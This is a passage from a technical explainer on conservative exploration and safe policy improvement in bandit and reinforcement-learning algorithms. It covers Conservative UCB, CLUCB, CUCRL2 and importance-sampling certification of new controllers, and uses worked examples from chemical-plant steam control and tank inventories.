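If the new setting is 5 per cent better than the incumbent, the budget never runs short again after the first trial. If it is only equally good, the algorithm has to collect enough data to show that the setting is worth at least 0.95 when α = 5 per cent, or 0.98 when α = 2 per cent. Showing 0.98 takes much longer because the interval has to be much narrower. The last shift on which the algorithm is forced to use the incumbent comes after six months, compared with 19 days for 0.95.

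### What the protection costs

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every round and its regret over $n$ rounds is of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L=\psi(n)$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the guarantee. BudgetFirst *multiplies* the ordinary regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB adds a separate amount, which matters less and less as the run gets longer.

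A more detailed version of the bound shows when the price is low. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between action $i$ and the best action, the main part of the price is

$$\frac{6L\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(\frac{1}{m_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{m_K}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. An incumbent that is nearly the best action has a small $\Delta_0$, so the plant loses little by running it while the budget refills. Alternatives that are clearly bad have large gaps, and the algorithm discards them after a few trials.

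No algorithm can avoid this kind of loss entirely. Suppose one of the $K$ alternatives might beat the incumbent by a small Δ, while the others fall short by Δ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling them apart takes at least about $1/(4\Delta^2)$ trials of each. Each trial of a worse action loses Δ, so the search loses about $K/(4\Delta)$ in total. The floor permits a total loss of $\alpha\mu_0 n$. If Δ is smaller than about $K/(4\alpha\mu_0 n)$, the search would exceed that limit, and the learner may never find the better action. Missing it for $n$ rounds loses $n\Delta$, which is about $K/(4\alpha\mu_0)$ when Δ is near that threshold.

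The formal theorem has a smaller constant. For any algorithm that respects the floor, some set of averages produces an expected regret of at least the larger of $K/(51.5\,\alpha\mu_0)$ and $\sqrt{Kn/51.5}$, even if the floor applies only in the last round. The second quantity doesn't involve α, and it is usually the larger one. With four alternatives, a default worth 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the first is larger only when α is below about 0.6 per cent. The theorem therefore proves that a very strict tolerance adds substantial regret, but it leaves open whether a 5 per cent tolerance must do so.

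Wu and colleagues ran simulations with the same numbers, using a default action with mean 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6, three worse ones at 0.4, and 10,000 rounds. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point. Conservative UCB's regret grew as α approached zero. With α fixed at 10 per cent, its average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the floor in the early rounds because it is designed to protect only the final total.

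The theoretical loss is far too high to predict the loss in these simulations. With α at 10 per cent and δ at 1 in 10,000, the detailed formula gives about 23,000, or about 5,400 with a tighter confidence interval, also from Wu and colleagues. Running the default action for all 10,000 rounds would lose only 1,000. The formula is useful for showing how the loss changes with α and $K$, but a manager couldn't use it to estimate the loss. The simulated run is also long by plant standards, since 10,000 shifts take more than nine years.

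*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses simulations to measure how much protection increases regret when a learner sees only which of two options a user prefers. One conservative learner's running total of reward, counting the better option of each pair, never fell below 99.1 per cent of the baseline's. Its regret was 1.39 times that of the same learner without protection, and always choosing the baseline produced 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In another comparison, the conservative learner's regret was 2.69 times that of the unprotected learner, which started at 86 per cent of the baseline on average and stayed below the floor for about 190 rounds.

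### When the baseline's value is unknown

If a plant does not know what its incumbent earns per shift, the algorithm can estimate this value, $\mu_0$, from the incumbent's own shifts, with an upper and a lower limit as for any other action. The estimate enters the budget twice, because incumbent shifts add to the total and the incumbent's value also sets the floor. After $T_0$ incumbent shifts in $t$ rounds, these two terms add up to $(T_0-(1-\alpha)t)\,\mu_0$. Wu and colleagues use the upper limit of $\mu_0$ here, because the expression is negative once the learner has run the alternatives for more than a fraction α of the time, which makes a high $\mu_0$ the cautious assumption. Before that point, the floor holds whatever the incumbent is worth.

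The first trial in the steam example therefore still comes after 19 shifts. The regret bound keeps the same form, except that the 6 in the detailed expression for the added regret becomes a 7. The difference was relatively small in the simulations.

### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

Wu and colleagues also analyse *adversarial* rewards, which can follow any sequence, including one designed to mislead the learner. These rewards have no stable average to estimate, so confidence intervals are useless. Only the default action keeps a fixed, known reward. The learner chooses partly at random so that an adversary can't predict its choices. It experiments only if its realised total would stay above the floor even with a reward of zero in the next round.

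The floor then holds with certainty, but the proven bound on the extra regret rises from the order of $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. For α = 2 per cent and a default worth 1, the factor due to $\alpha\mu_0$ rises from 50 to 2,500. Wu and colleagues don't know whether the problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound.

Some later researchers object to using a percentage. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that a (1 − α) guarantee lets total losses grow in proportion to time. At 5 per cent, a plant with 1,095 shifts a year could lose the value of about 55 shifts every year without breaking the guarantee. An *additive* guarantee instead limits the total loss relative to the baseline to an amount that stays constant or grows very slowly.

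Tor Lattimore proved a result that limits what an additive guarantee can achieve with a typical incumbent. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains it as a conflict between exploration and safety. To keep its loss to one fixed action constant, a learner must choose that action almost all the time, so it can't find out whether another has become better, and in the worst case its regret grows in proportion to time. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem disappears if the baseline itself sometimes picks every action.

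*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) relaxes that condition for actions that combine several components. The baseline has to use each component sometimes, but not every combination. The algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner. It doubles the learner's share when the data show a large enough advantage, and restarts with a smaller share when the learner's own regret exceeds its allowance. The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of time, even with adversarial rewards. This guarantee covers the expected loss at any time fixed in advance, whereas Wu and colleagues' version for random rewards holds with high probability at all times at once. A control system that always responds to the same conditions with the same valve position doesn't meet the condition on the baseline, so engineers would first have to add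 deliberate variation to it.

### Conditions that change from round to round

In practice, the best steam setting depends on the feed. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to varying conditions. It describes each available action and the current conditions together by a list of $d$ numbers called *features*, written φ. For a column, these might include the feed rate, the feed composition and the steam flow. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\langle\theta^*,\varphi\rangle$, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. A trial on a light feed therefore also tells us about heavy feeds.

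The floor becomes $1-\alpha$ times the reward the baseline would have received in the conditions that occurred, so a week of good feed raises both the floor and the learner's reward. Kazerouni and colleagues estimate the weights by least squares and build a region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. Their algorithm, CLUCB, picks the action that would be best under the most favourable weights in the region. It then adds the new action's features to those of all its past trials and calculates the total reward under the least favourable weights. If that reward plus the baseline's known reward stays above the floor, the algorithm runs the action. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

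The proven bound on the loss that the guarantee adds doesn't grow with time, because CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times. The bound does grow with the square of the number of features and, if the baseline might already be optimal, roughly with $1/\alpha^2$. CLUCB is also limited because it models reward as a weighted sum of the features. A column loses money with too little steam and with too much, and a straight line can't represent an optimum in the middle. Engineers can add the square of the steam flow as a feature, but each added feature raises the bound on the added loss.

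In simulations with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB followed the baseline at first and later approached the performance of the unprotected version. CLUCB never broke the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unprotected version broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

A NIPS reviewer of *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2017) asked whether the failure probability δ applied to each round or to the whole run. The simulations covered 40,000 rounds with δ = 0.001, so if each round had its own one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, at least one failure would be almost certain. Buyers of a learning controller would therefore do well to ask the same question. In this paper, δ applies to the whole run, because the confidence region contains the true weights in all rounds at once with probability 1 − δ. The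 paper's final theorem states the guarantee that way.

Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm for a baseline whose earnings are unknown. They warn that even a good estimate of those earnings may be of little help in estimating the weights, because the baseline's data cover only a limited range of actions. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) covers the case where the learner knows only the probabilities of the current conditions, as when a plant must choose its settings before the laboratory has analysed the feed. This uncertainty adds another fixed amount to the regret bound.

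### A less cautious budget test

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) investigated why these algorithms keep using the baseline for so long. It simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true loss budget, and its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's. Most of Conservative UCB's extra regret therefore came from underestimating the budget.

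Conservative UCB subtracts a separate safety margin for each action, and each margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of times that action has been tried. If four actions are tried 25 times each, their margins are proportional to 5 each, or 20 in total, whereas a single margin for all 100 trials would be proportional to 10. Garcelon and colleagues therefore start from the total reward the trials earned and subtract a single margin for chance. Unlike Conservative UCB, their algorithm responds to the most promising action failing the budget test by trying the most promising action that passes, and it uses the baseline only if none does.

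They tested both changes on 70 random problems, each with ten actions, a million rounds and α = 5 per cent. They reported results for the problem on which the full algorithm improved least. On that problem, the pooled margin reduced regret by 43 per cent, the new selection rule by 12 per cent, and the two together by more than 51 per cent. Regret also fell by more than half in a test built from real ratings of jokes. The proven regret bound is of the same order as before, so the evidence for the improvement comes from simulations.

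Other papers change the floor. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to each round separately. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) and *SHPRR* (2026) apply it to realised rewards. Garcelon and colleagues also consider a floor that applies only at scheduled checkpoints.

### Assumptions that a plant breaks

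Wu and colleagues assume independent noise. Kazerouni and colleagues make the slightly weaker assumption that the noise averages zero whatever happened before. Plant results usually fail both conditions, because a bad batch of feed or a sticking valve affects several shifts in a row. If results from consecutive shifts have a correlation of 0.5, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval calculated without allowing for this contains the true average only about 74 per cent of the time. The budget test depends on such intervals, so it would approve experiments that could exceed the budget.

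The guarantee also depends on the averages staying fixed. Suppose engineers enter the incumbent's value as 1.00, but better feed would now let it earn 1.10. With α = 5 per cent, a learning controller that earns 0.96 still adds to its recorded budget, although it is almost 13 per cent behind the incumbent. Kazerouni and colleagues' version can correct for this if the plant measures the feed and the features describe its effect properly, but it can't correct for unmeasured fouling.

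Delays cause a similar error. The algorithms are designed to receive the result of one round before choosing the next action, but a laboratory may take hours to report product quality. Hu and colleagues call the losses that build up during the delay a "hidden debt". *Prudent-Banker* therefore requires stronger evidence against the baseline before it gives the learner a larger share of the decisions, and the extra margin grows with the square root of the total delay.

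The most serious problem for process control is that bandit algorithms assume today's action can't affect tomorrow's reward. Suppose the incumbent normally earns 1 per shift. A trial upsets the column and earns 0.7, and the incumbent earns only 0.6 in the next shift while it restores normal operation. The trial loses 0.7 in total across the two shifts, but Conservative UCB records a loss of only 0.3 because it credits every incumbent shift with the known value of 1. If the algorithm is estimating the incumbent's value instead, the poor recovery shift lowers that estimate, which lowers the floor the algorithm has to meet.

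The adversarial version doesn't solve this either. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret is the wrong measure when rewards react to past actions, because it compares actions within a history that the learner's own choices created. A guarantee for such a column has to count the recovery shift against the trial that caused it, which requires an MDP. Garcelon and colleagues found that even defining the floor is much harder in a process without separate episodes.

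## What changes when today's action affects tomorrow's plant?

Suppose a column makes 100 tonnes of product a shift and customers take 100 tonnes. The incumbent keeps another 100 tonnes in a tank between the column and the customers. A learning controller tries a new steam setting for one shift, and the column makes only 60 tonnes. Sales don't drop, because the missing 40 tonnes come out of the tank. The incumbent then takes over and refills the tank to 100 tonnes over the next four shifts, which leaves only 90 tonnes a shift to sell.

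If the reward is tonnes sold, Conservative UCB records the trial as a success. With a 5 per cent tolerance, the floor rises by 95 tonnes a shift. The algorithm adds 5 tonnes to the loss budget for the trial and another 20 for the four incumbent shifts, which it credits with their usual 100 tonnes each. In fact, each of those four shifts sold 5 tonnes less than the floor requires, so the true budget falls by 15 tonnes while the recorded budget rises by 25.

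Fouling in a heat exchanger does the same damage more slowly. One shift of overheating can leave deposits that raise steam consumption for months, and the incumbent controller can't remove them by adjusting valves.

In a bandit problem, returning to the default action always adds to the budget. Garcelon and colleagues point out that this fails in an MDP, because exploration may leave the plant in a state that the incumbent would never have reached. An action that looks harmless when taken can also lead to a state from which the controller cannot meet the floor.

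### Four ways to write the floor

Garcelon and colleagues weighed four versions of the floor. The simplest replaces each action's reward in the bandit formula with the long-run average reward of the policy in use, which is called the policy's *gain* and written $g$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}g^{\pi_i}\ge(1-\alpha)\,t\,g^{b}$$

Here $b$ stands for the baseline. This version ignores the time a policy takes to settle. Suppose a plant under a new policy would sell 102 tonnes a shift in the long run, but first spends ten shifts filling the tank and sells 80 tonnes in each. After those ten shifts it has sold 800 tonnes, far below the floor of 950, yet the formula counts 1,020.

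Managers would probably prefer a floor on the reward that the plant actually receives:

$$r_1+\dots+r_t\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\big(r_1^{b}+\dots+r_t^{b}\big)$$

The slack that this condition needs for bad luck grows with √t, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. If sales per shift have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the total has a standard deviation of 100 tonnes over 100 shifts and 1,000 tonnes over 10,000. Garcelon and colleagues object that the condition would become looser and looser. The slack does grow in tonnes, but it shrinks from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of sales. A bigger practical obstacle is that nobody can observe the baseline's rewards, $r_1^{b}$ to $r_t^{b}$, because the plant runs only one controller at a time. This obstacle doesn't arise in Wu and colleagues' adversarial version, where the default action always gives the same known reward.

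The third version takes the full expectation of both sides, averaging over everything that could have happened, including the policies the learner would have chosen after different results. This version accounts for the drained tank correctly, but engineers observe only one history of the plant, so they can't estimate the average from data. They could build a model of the plant and replay the whole learning algorithm in it many times. This would take an enormous amount of computation, and a model error of $\varepsilon_t$ per step would add up to about $t\,\varepsilon_t$ over $t$ steps. Garcelon and colleagues argue that $\varepsilon_t$ can't fall fast enough to stop this total from growing.

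They settled on a *conditional expectation*. It treats the policies that the learner actually ran as a fixed schedule and averages only over the plant's own randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,s_1,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Big]\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,s_1,\pi_b\Big]$$

Imagine thousands of identical plants that all start with 100 tonnes in the tank and follow the same schedule of policies. Their average sales must be at least 95 per cent of the average at plants that ran the incumbent throughout. This comparison doesn't penalise the learner for bad luck, but it does for draining the tank, because the plants that kept the incumbent never drained theirs. Since the schedule depends on random results, the condition has to hold at every step with high probability.

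### The value of starting in a good state

To check this condition, an algorithm has to predict how much reward a policy will collect over a limited time from a given state. The gain supplies the long-run rate. The *bias*, written $h(s)$, is the total reward that the policy gains or loses relative to that rate because it starts in state $s$. In the tank example, every tonne missing from the tank is a tonne that the incumbent will eventually fail to sell. If the bias is zero at the normal stock of 100 tonnes, it is −40 at 60 tonnes. The exact relation is

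$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,s_1=s,\pi\Big]=t\,g^{\pi}+h^{\pi}(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[h^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Starting from 60 tonnes, four incumbent shifts sell 400 − 40 − 0 = 360 tonnes, which matches the four shifts at 90.

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm assumes the worst case, so it doesn't have to track the states in which each policy starts and finishes. It uses the *span* of the bias, $\mathrm{sp}(h)$, which is the highest bias minus the lowest. The tank's bias runs from −100 when the tank is empty to +200 when it is full, so the span is 300 tonnes. The total reward over any period lies within one span of $t\,g$, so the span covers the most reward that a change of starting state could lose. At 5 tonnes a shift, the incumbent needs 60 shifts to make up 300 tonnes.

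### How CUCRL2 chooses a policy

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm is called CUCRL2. It adds a budget test to UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm for MDPs. CUCRL2 divides time into episodes and keeps to one policy throughout each. The plant doesn't reset between these episodes. At the start of each one, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. It builds a *confidence set* of models. For every combination of state and action, it calculates the average reward and how often each next state followed, with margins that narrow as the number of visits grows. Any model within all the margins is plausible. Data from the incumbent's episodes count too.
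2. It searches the plausible models and all policies for the pair with the highest gain. The result is the optimistic policy, the one that UCRL2 would run.
3. It works out the lowest gain $g^-$ that this policy could have in any plausible model, with a matching bias $h^-$. It already holds such pessimistic figures for the policies it ran earlier.
4. It tests whether the total reward would stay above the floor even if all the pessimistic figures were true.
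5. If the test succeeds, it runs the optimistic policy for the whole episode. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

An episode ends when the number of visits to some combination of state and action has doubled, or when the episode has lasted one step longer than the one before. The limit on length matters because the test requires a bound, set in advance, on how long the algorithm might be stuck with a bad policy.

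If $T_j$ is the length of episode $j$, the test before episode $k$ is, apart from a small numerical tolerance,

$$\sum_{j<k}\Big[T_j\big(g_j^- -(1-\alpha)g^b\big)-\mathrm{sp}(h_j^-)\Big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sp}(h^b)+\min\big\{0,\,(T_{k-1}+1)\big(g_k^- -(1-\alpha)g^b\big)\big\}-\mathrm{sp}(h_k^-)\ge 0$$

The sum is the recorded budget from past episodes, with a transition charge for each. The next term allows for the possibility that the baseline would have started in a favourable state. The last two terms cover the worst that the proposed episode could do. For episodes in which the baseline ran, $g_j^-$ and $h_j^-$ are the baseline's own known gain and bias. (The main text of the paper prints the test with $g^b$ instead of $(1-\alpha)g^b$ for past episodes. Running the baseline could then never build up a budget. The proof in the appendix uses the version above.)

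The charges make CUCRL2 far more cautious than Conservative UCB. In an inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues used as a test, the baseline had a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With α = 5 per cent, each baseline step adds about 0.028 to the budget, so a baseline episode must last at least 24 steps to offset its charge. A shorter episode lowers the recorded budget, even though the baseline is running as usual. Episode $k$ can last at most $k$ steps, so this happens in each of the first 23 episodes.

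If the algorithm can guarantee nothing about the policy it wants to try, it must run at least 85 baseline episodes, or about 3,700 steps, before its first trial. Conservative UCB would allow a one-step trial after 19 steps. Part of the 3,700-step wait arises because the algorithm makes a separate allowance for bias in each episode. When the baseline runs for many episodes in a row, the bias at the end of one episode cancels the bias at the start of the next, so a single allowance would cover the whole run and cut the wait to about 860 steps.

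CUCRL2 also requires the baseline's gain and bias. A historian can supply a good estimate of the gain. The bias is harder to estimate, because it depends on how the incumbent performs from states that a well-run plant rarely visits, such as an empty tank. If neither is known, Garcelon and colleagues suggest using an optimistic estimate of the baseline for the floor and a pessimistic one for the reward it has earned, which they admit is very cautious. Suppose the model estimates the incumbent's gain only to within 3 per cent. The algorithm would then credit each incumbent step with 0.97 and raise the floor by 0.95 × 1.03, or about 0.98. Running the incumbent couldn't build a budget until the uncertainty fell below about 2.6 per cent.

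### What the guarantee costs in a continuing process

Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CUCRL2 stays above the floor at every step. Its regret over $T$ steps is of order √T, as it is for UCRL2 without the floor. The proven limit on the number of steps the baseline has to run also grows with √T. For the bandit algorithm Conservative UCB, Garcelon and colleagues describe this number as constant, although Wu and colleagues' bound contains a factor that grows with the logarithm of the run's length. Planning a run of 40,000 steps instead of 10,000 doubles the √T part of CUCRL2's limit. With four alternatives and δ = 5 per cent, it raises the logarithmic factor in Wu and colleagues' bound by 13 per cent.

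Much of the √T comes from the transition charges, because every episode adds one. Each episode can be at most one step longer than the last, so a run of $T$ steps contains at least about √(2T) episodes, or 374 in a run of 70,000 steps. Chance variation in how the plant moves between states contributes another term of the same order. The share of the run spent on the baseline still shrinks towards zero.

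The bound shows how the number of baseline steps grows, but it can't be used to predict that number. With α and δ both at 5 per cent, one term of the formula gives 135 million baseline steps for the inventory problem, though the whole run was only 70,000 steps.

### Damage that no policy can undo

The proofs assume that the MDP is *ergodic*, meaning that under any policy the plant can eventually reach every state from every other state. Two travel times describe how easily the plant recovers from a mistake. The *diameter* $D$ is the expected time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for that trip. The *worst-case diameter* $\Upsilon$ is the same time using the *slowest* policy. Refilling the tank might take a few shifts under the fastest policy, but could take a year under one that barely produces more than it sells.

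UCRL2 needs only the ordinary diameter because it uses optimistic values, which can be calculated as if the best route between states were available. CUCRL2 also needs pessimistic values for policies it has already run, and those policies may take a long time to get from one state to another. The limit on baseline steps therefore contains $(D+\Upsilon)^2$.

An irreversible event, such as a trial that poisons a catalyst which no setting can restore, breaks the assumption. The time needed to return to the healthy state is then infinite, and so is the bound on baseline steps. The protection also fails. If the incumbent earned 1.00 a shift with the healthy catalyst and earns 0.90 now, the test still counts each of its shifts as 1.00. With α = 5 per cent, each incumbent shift adds 0.05 to the recorded budget but takes 0.05 from the true one. The algorithm's only remedy is to fall back on the incumbent,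 which in this case increases the shortfall.

Replacing the catalyst at the next planned shutdown would make the damage reversible in principle, but it would hardly improve the bound. A controller that decides every three minutes takes about 350,000 steps during a two-year wait, and the bound includes the square of that number.

The ergodicity assumption is stronger than some problems require. Garcelon and colleagues' inventory model violates it, because a policy of never ordering leaves the stock at zero permanently. CUCRL2 still met its performance floor in their tests. They leave open whether conservative exploration in a continuing process is possible without relying on ergodicity or the worst-case diameter.

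### Tests on inventory and maintenance

In the inventory problem, a manager with room for six items decides each month how many to order, without knowing the demand. Orders, storage and sales all affect the reward. The baseline tops up the stock to four items and has a gain of 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70,000 steps and averaged the results of 100 runs for several values of α.

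At first, CUCRL2 had to run the baseline, so its regret grew at the same rate as the baseline's. This phase lasted longer when α was smaller. CUCRL2 then alternated between the baseline and exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. It never fell below the floor for any α. UCRL2 learned faster but fell below the floor in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

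At one decision a month, the run's 70,000 decisions would take more than 5,800 years. A controller that decides every three minutes would make that many in 146 days, but a real column has many more possible states than the seven stock levels in this problem. The 5 per cent tolerance is also looser than it looks, because Garcelon and colleagues rescaled the rewards, some of which are losses, to lie between 0 and 1. This adds a constant, so 5 per cent of the rescaled reward is a larger share of the actual profit.

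A second test involved machine components that wear out under a shared load, with 121 states and four actions. The tolerance was only 0.1 per cent. UCRL2 was below the floor for 53 per cent of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures, whereas CUCRL2 never fell below it. The baseline had a gain of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the best policy, and chose a random action 30 per cent of the time. Those random actions gave the algorithm information about alternatives while it was running the baseline, which a plant's existing controller wouldn't normally do.

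In both tests, the algorithm differed slightly from the one in the proofs. It used simplified confidence intervals, and it recalculated the value of past policies whenever new data arrived. The recalculation improves the estimate of the budget but invalidates the proof of the regret bound.

### Batches that start afresh

Some plants do reset. Operators charge a batch reactor, run it for a fixed time, empty it and begin again. If $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of a batch under policy π, the floor looks almost the same as in a bandit problem:

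$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}V^{\pi_j}\ge(1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}$$

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for this case, CUCB-VI, needs no transition charges and no ergodicity assumption. It computes a lower bound on the proposed policy's value for one batch, and runs the baseline if the total might fall below the floor. The number of baseline batches grows logarithmically with the length of the run. On a small maze with ten-step episodes and α = 5 per cent, the unprotected version was below the floor for 83 per cent of the first 300 episodes.

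Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the budget for exploration needn't keep growing with the number of batches. Suppose an ordinary learning algorithm loses at most $\xi\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ batches compared with the best policy. The best policy itself earns more than the floor requires, by $\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0$ per batch, where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's value and $\Delta_0$ is its distance from the best policy. The learner's total shortfall below the floor is therefore at most

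$$\xi\sqrt{n}-(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)\,n\;\le\;\frac{\xi^2}{4(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)}$$

The left side rises and then falls, because a learner that keeps improving eventually earns more than the floor requires. With a baseline worth 1 per batch, a best policy worth 1.05, α = 5 per cent and ξ = 3, the shortfall peaks at 22.5 after 225 batches, and 450 baseline batches are enough to cover it however long the run lasts. The BudgetFirst rule, which covers the worst loss over the whole run, would need 6,000 baseline batches for a run of 10,000.

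This shortcut requires knowing $\Delta_0$, and therefore how good the best policy is before finding it. Yang, Wu and colleagues show that when $\Delta_0$ is unknown, algorithms with a running budget test can achieve the same regret up to a constant factor. Their bound on the loss caused by the floor is smaller than Garcelon and colleagues' by a factor of about $SH^2$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps in a batch. With seven states and 24 steps, the factor is about 4,000. The bound also matches their lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds cover bandits and fixed-length episodes, so they don't settle whether the √T loss is unavoidable for a continuing plant.

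Dividing operation into batches keeps the comparison with the baseline sound only if each batch starts afresh. CUCB-VI allows the starting state to vary and compares the learner with what the baseline would earn from that same state. If the learner fouls the reactor's cooling jacket and the baseline would now earn 90 per batch instead of 100, the floor for the next batch drops by 10 per cent, so the damage makes the guarantee easier for the learner to meet. Engineers can prevent this by treating the whole campaign between cleanings as one episode, but that makes $H$ much larger and leaves far fewer episodes to learn from.

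The floor also applies to the total over all batches, so good batches can make up for a bad one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) apply the floor to each episode separately in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*.

### A floor for every run

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, return to the realised outcomes that Garcelon and colleagues had ruled out. One of their examples is data-centre cooling, where an old rule-based controller reliably keeps the temperature in range but wastes energy. They let the learner maximise expected reward while limiting a separate cost, such as overheating. At every step $h$ of every episode, the learner's accumulated cost $J_h$ must satisfy

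$$J_h\le(1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger}+h\,b$$

Here $J_h^{\dagger}$ is the cost that the old controller would have accumulated under *the same* random disturbances, and λ and $b$ set the tolerance. Since both controllers face the same weather and load, bad luck affects both costs, so the condition doesn't need extra slack for noise.

The old controller's path still can't be observed, so Yang, Li and colleagues limit how far the learner's actions may be from those the old controller would choose in the current state. They assume known limits on how sharply the cost and the next state can respond to a change in action, and on how long a disturbance persists under the old controller. The second limit means that if two copies of the plant differ and the old controller runs both, the difference $k$ steps later is at most $p(k)$ times the original.

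This function $p$ expresses the difference between a drained tank and a fouled exchanger. If the incumbent closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap at each step, a disturbance of one unit adds up to five units over all later steps. If the incumbent can't correct the disturbance at all, it adds up to 480 units over a day of three-minute steps, and the learner may depart from the incumbent's actions only very slightly. The learner is similarly restricted near an abrupt threshold, such as the point at which a column floods, because a small change in action can cause a very large change in the next state. The guarantee holds with certainty from the first episode, but only if the engineers' figures are correct. If they underestimate how long a disturbance lasts, the learner can exceed the limit without any warning from the algorithm.

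Several of the newest papers on baseline protection, including those by Hu and colleagues and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, study bandits, where no plant state carries over from one action to the next. For systems with a state, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still lists simultaneous guarantees of stability, safety and efficient learning during exploration as an open problem.

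## How can a controller be certified from logged data before it runs?

Conservative exploration limits what a plant loses while a controller learns on it. With *safe policy improvement*, engineers avoid experiments on the plant and use the incumbent's records to prove a statement about the new policy before installing it:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The tolerance ζ is in the same units as the expected return $J$. With γ = 0.95, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 20, so a ζ of 2 permits a loss of 0.1 per step. Strict versions of the guarantee set ζ to zero. The failure probability δ is taken over the randomness in the records. If the incumbent could run the same two years many times, each run would leave different records and lead to a different new policy. At most a fraction δ of those policies could have an expected return more than ζ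 below the incumbent's.

An algorithm could meet this condition by always returning the baseline, so the difficulty lies in finding something better without breaking it.

### Reweighting old batches

Suppose operators make two decisions in every batch. Each time, they choose high steam with probability 0.2 and low steam with probability 0.8. A proposed policy would choose high steam with probability 0.6. Nobody has run it, but the records contain batches that it could have produced. A batch with high steam both times is nine times as likely under the new policy (0.36 against 0.04), so its result should count nine times. A batch with low steam both times should count a quarter (0.16 against 0.64). The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of what the new policy would earn. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The weight of a batch with $T$ decisions is

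$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the estimate into a test. They rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, multiply each by its weight, and cap the result at some value $c$. If the capped results of $n$ batches have mean $\bar X_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$, the new policy's true performance lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, above

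$$\bar X_c-s_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Capping can only lower the average, so the limit remains valid. Raising the cap keeps more of the good results but makes the last term larger.

In the steam example, no weight exceeds 9, so a cap of 9 changes nothing. Suppose the weighted returns average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 5 per cent. With 1,000 batches, the lower limit is 0.44. If the incumbent averages 0.50, the new policy fails the test even though its estimated average is higher. With 10,000 batches, the limit rises to 0.57 and the policy passes.

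The new controller would already have passed a t-test on 1,000 batches, with a lower limit of 0.55. But the t-test assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful when a few batches carry very large weights. Thomas and colleagues also try the bootstrap, which estimates the spread of the average by resampling the records thousands of times. They call an algorithm *semi-safe* if its guarantee depends on such an approximation. In 100,000 trials on skewed random numbers that resemble weighted returns, the capped formula never produced a limit above the true mean, although its permitted error rate was 5 per cent. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 per cent, and the t-test's approached 5 per cent from below as the sample grew. On other data, the error rate of either the bootstrap or the t-test could exceed 5 per cent.

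An algorithm may consider thousands of policies in its search, and testing them all on the same records could make a false pass more likely. With just two policies, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could be as high as 2δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the batches to choose a single candidate and test it once on the rest. If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the plant keeps its existing controller. This procedure limits the chance of passing a bad policy to δ, but it doesn't limit how often the algorithm rejects a good one.

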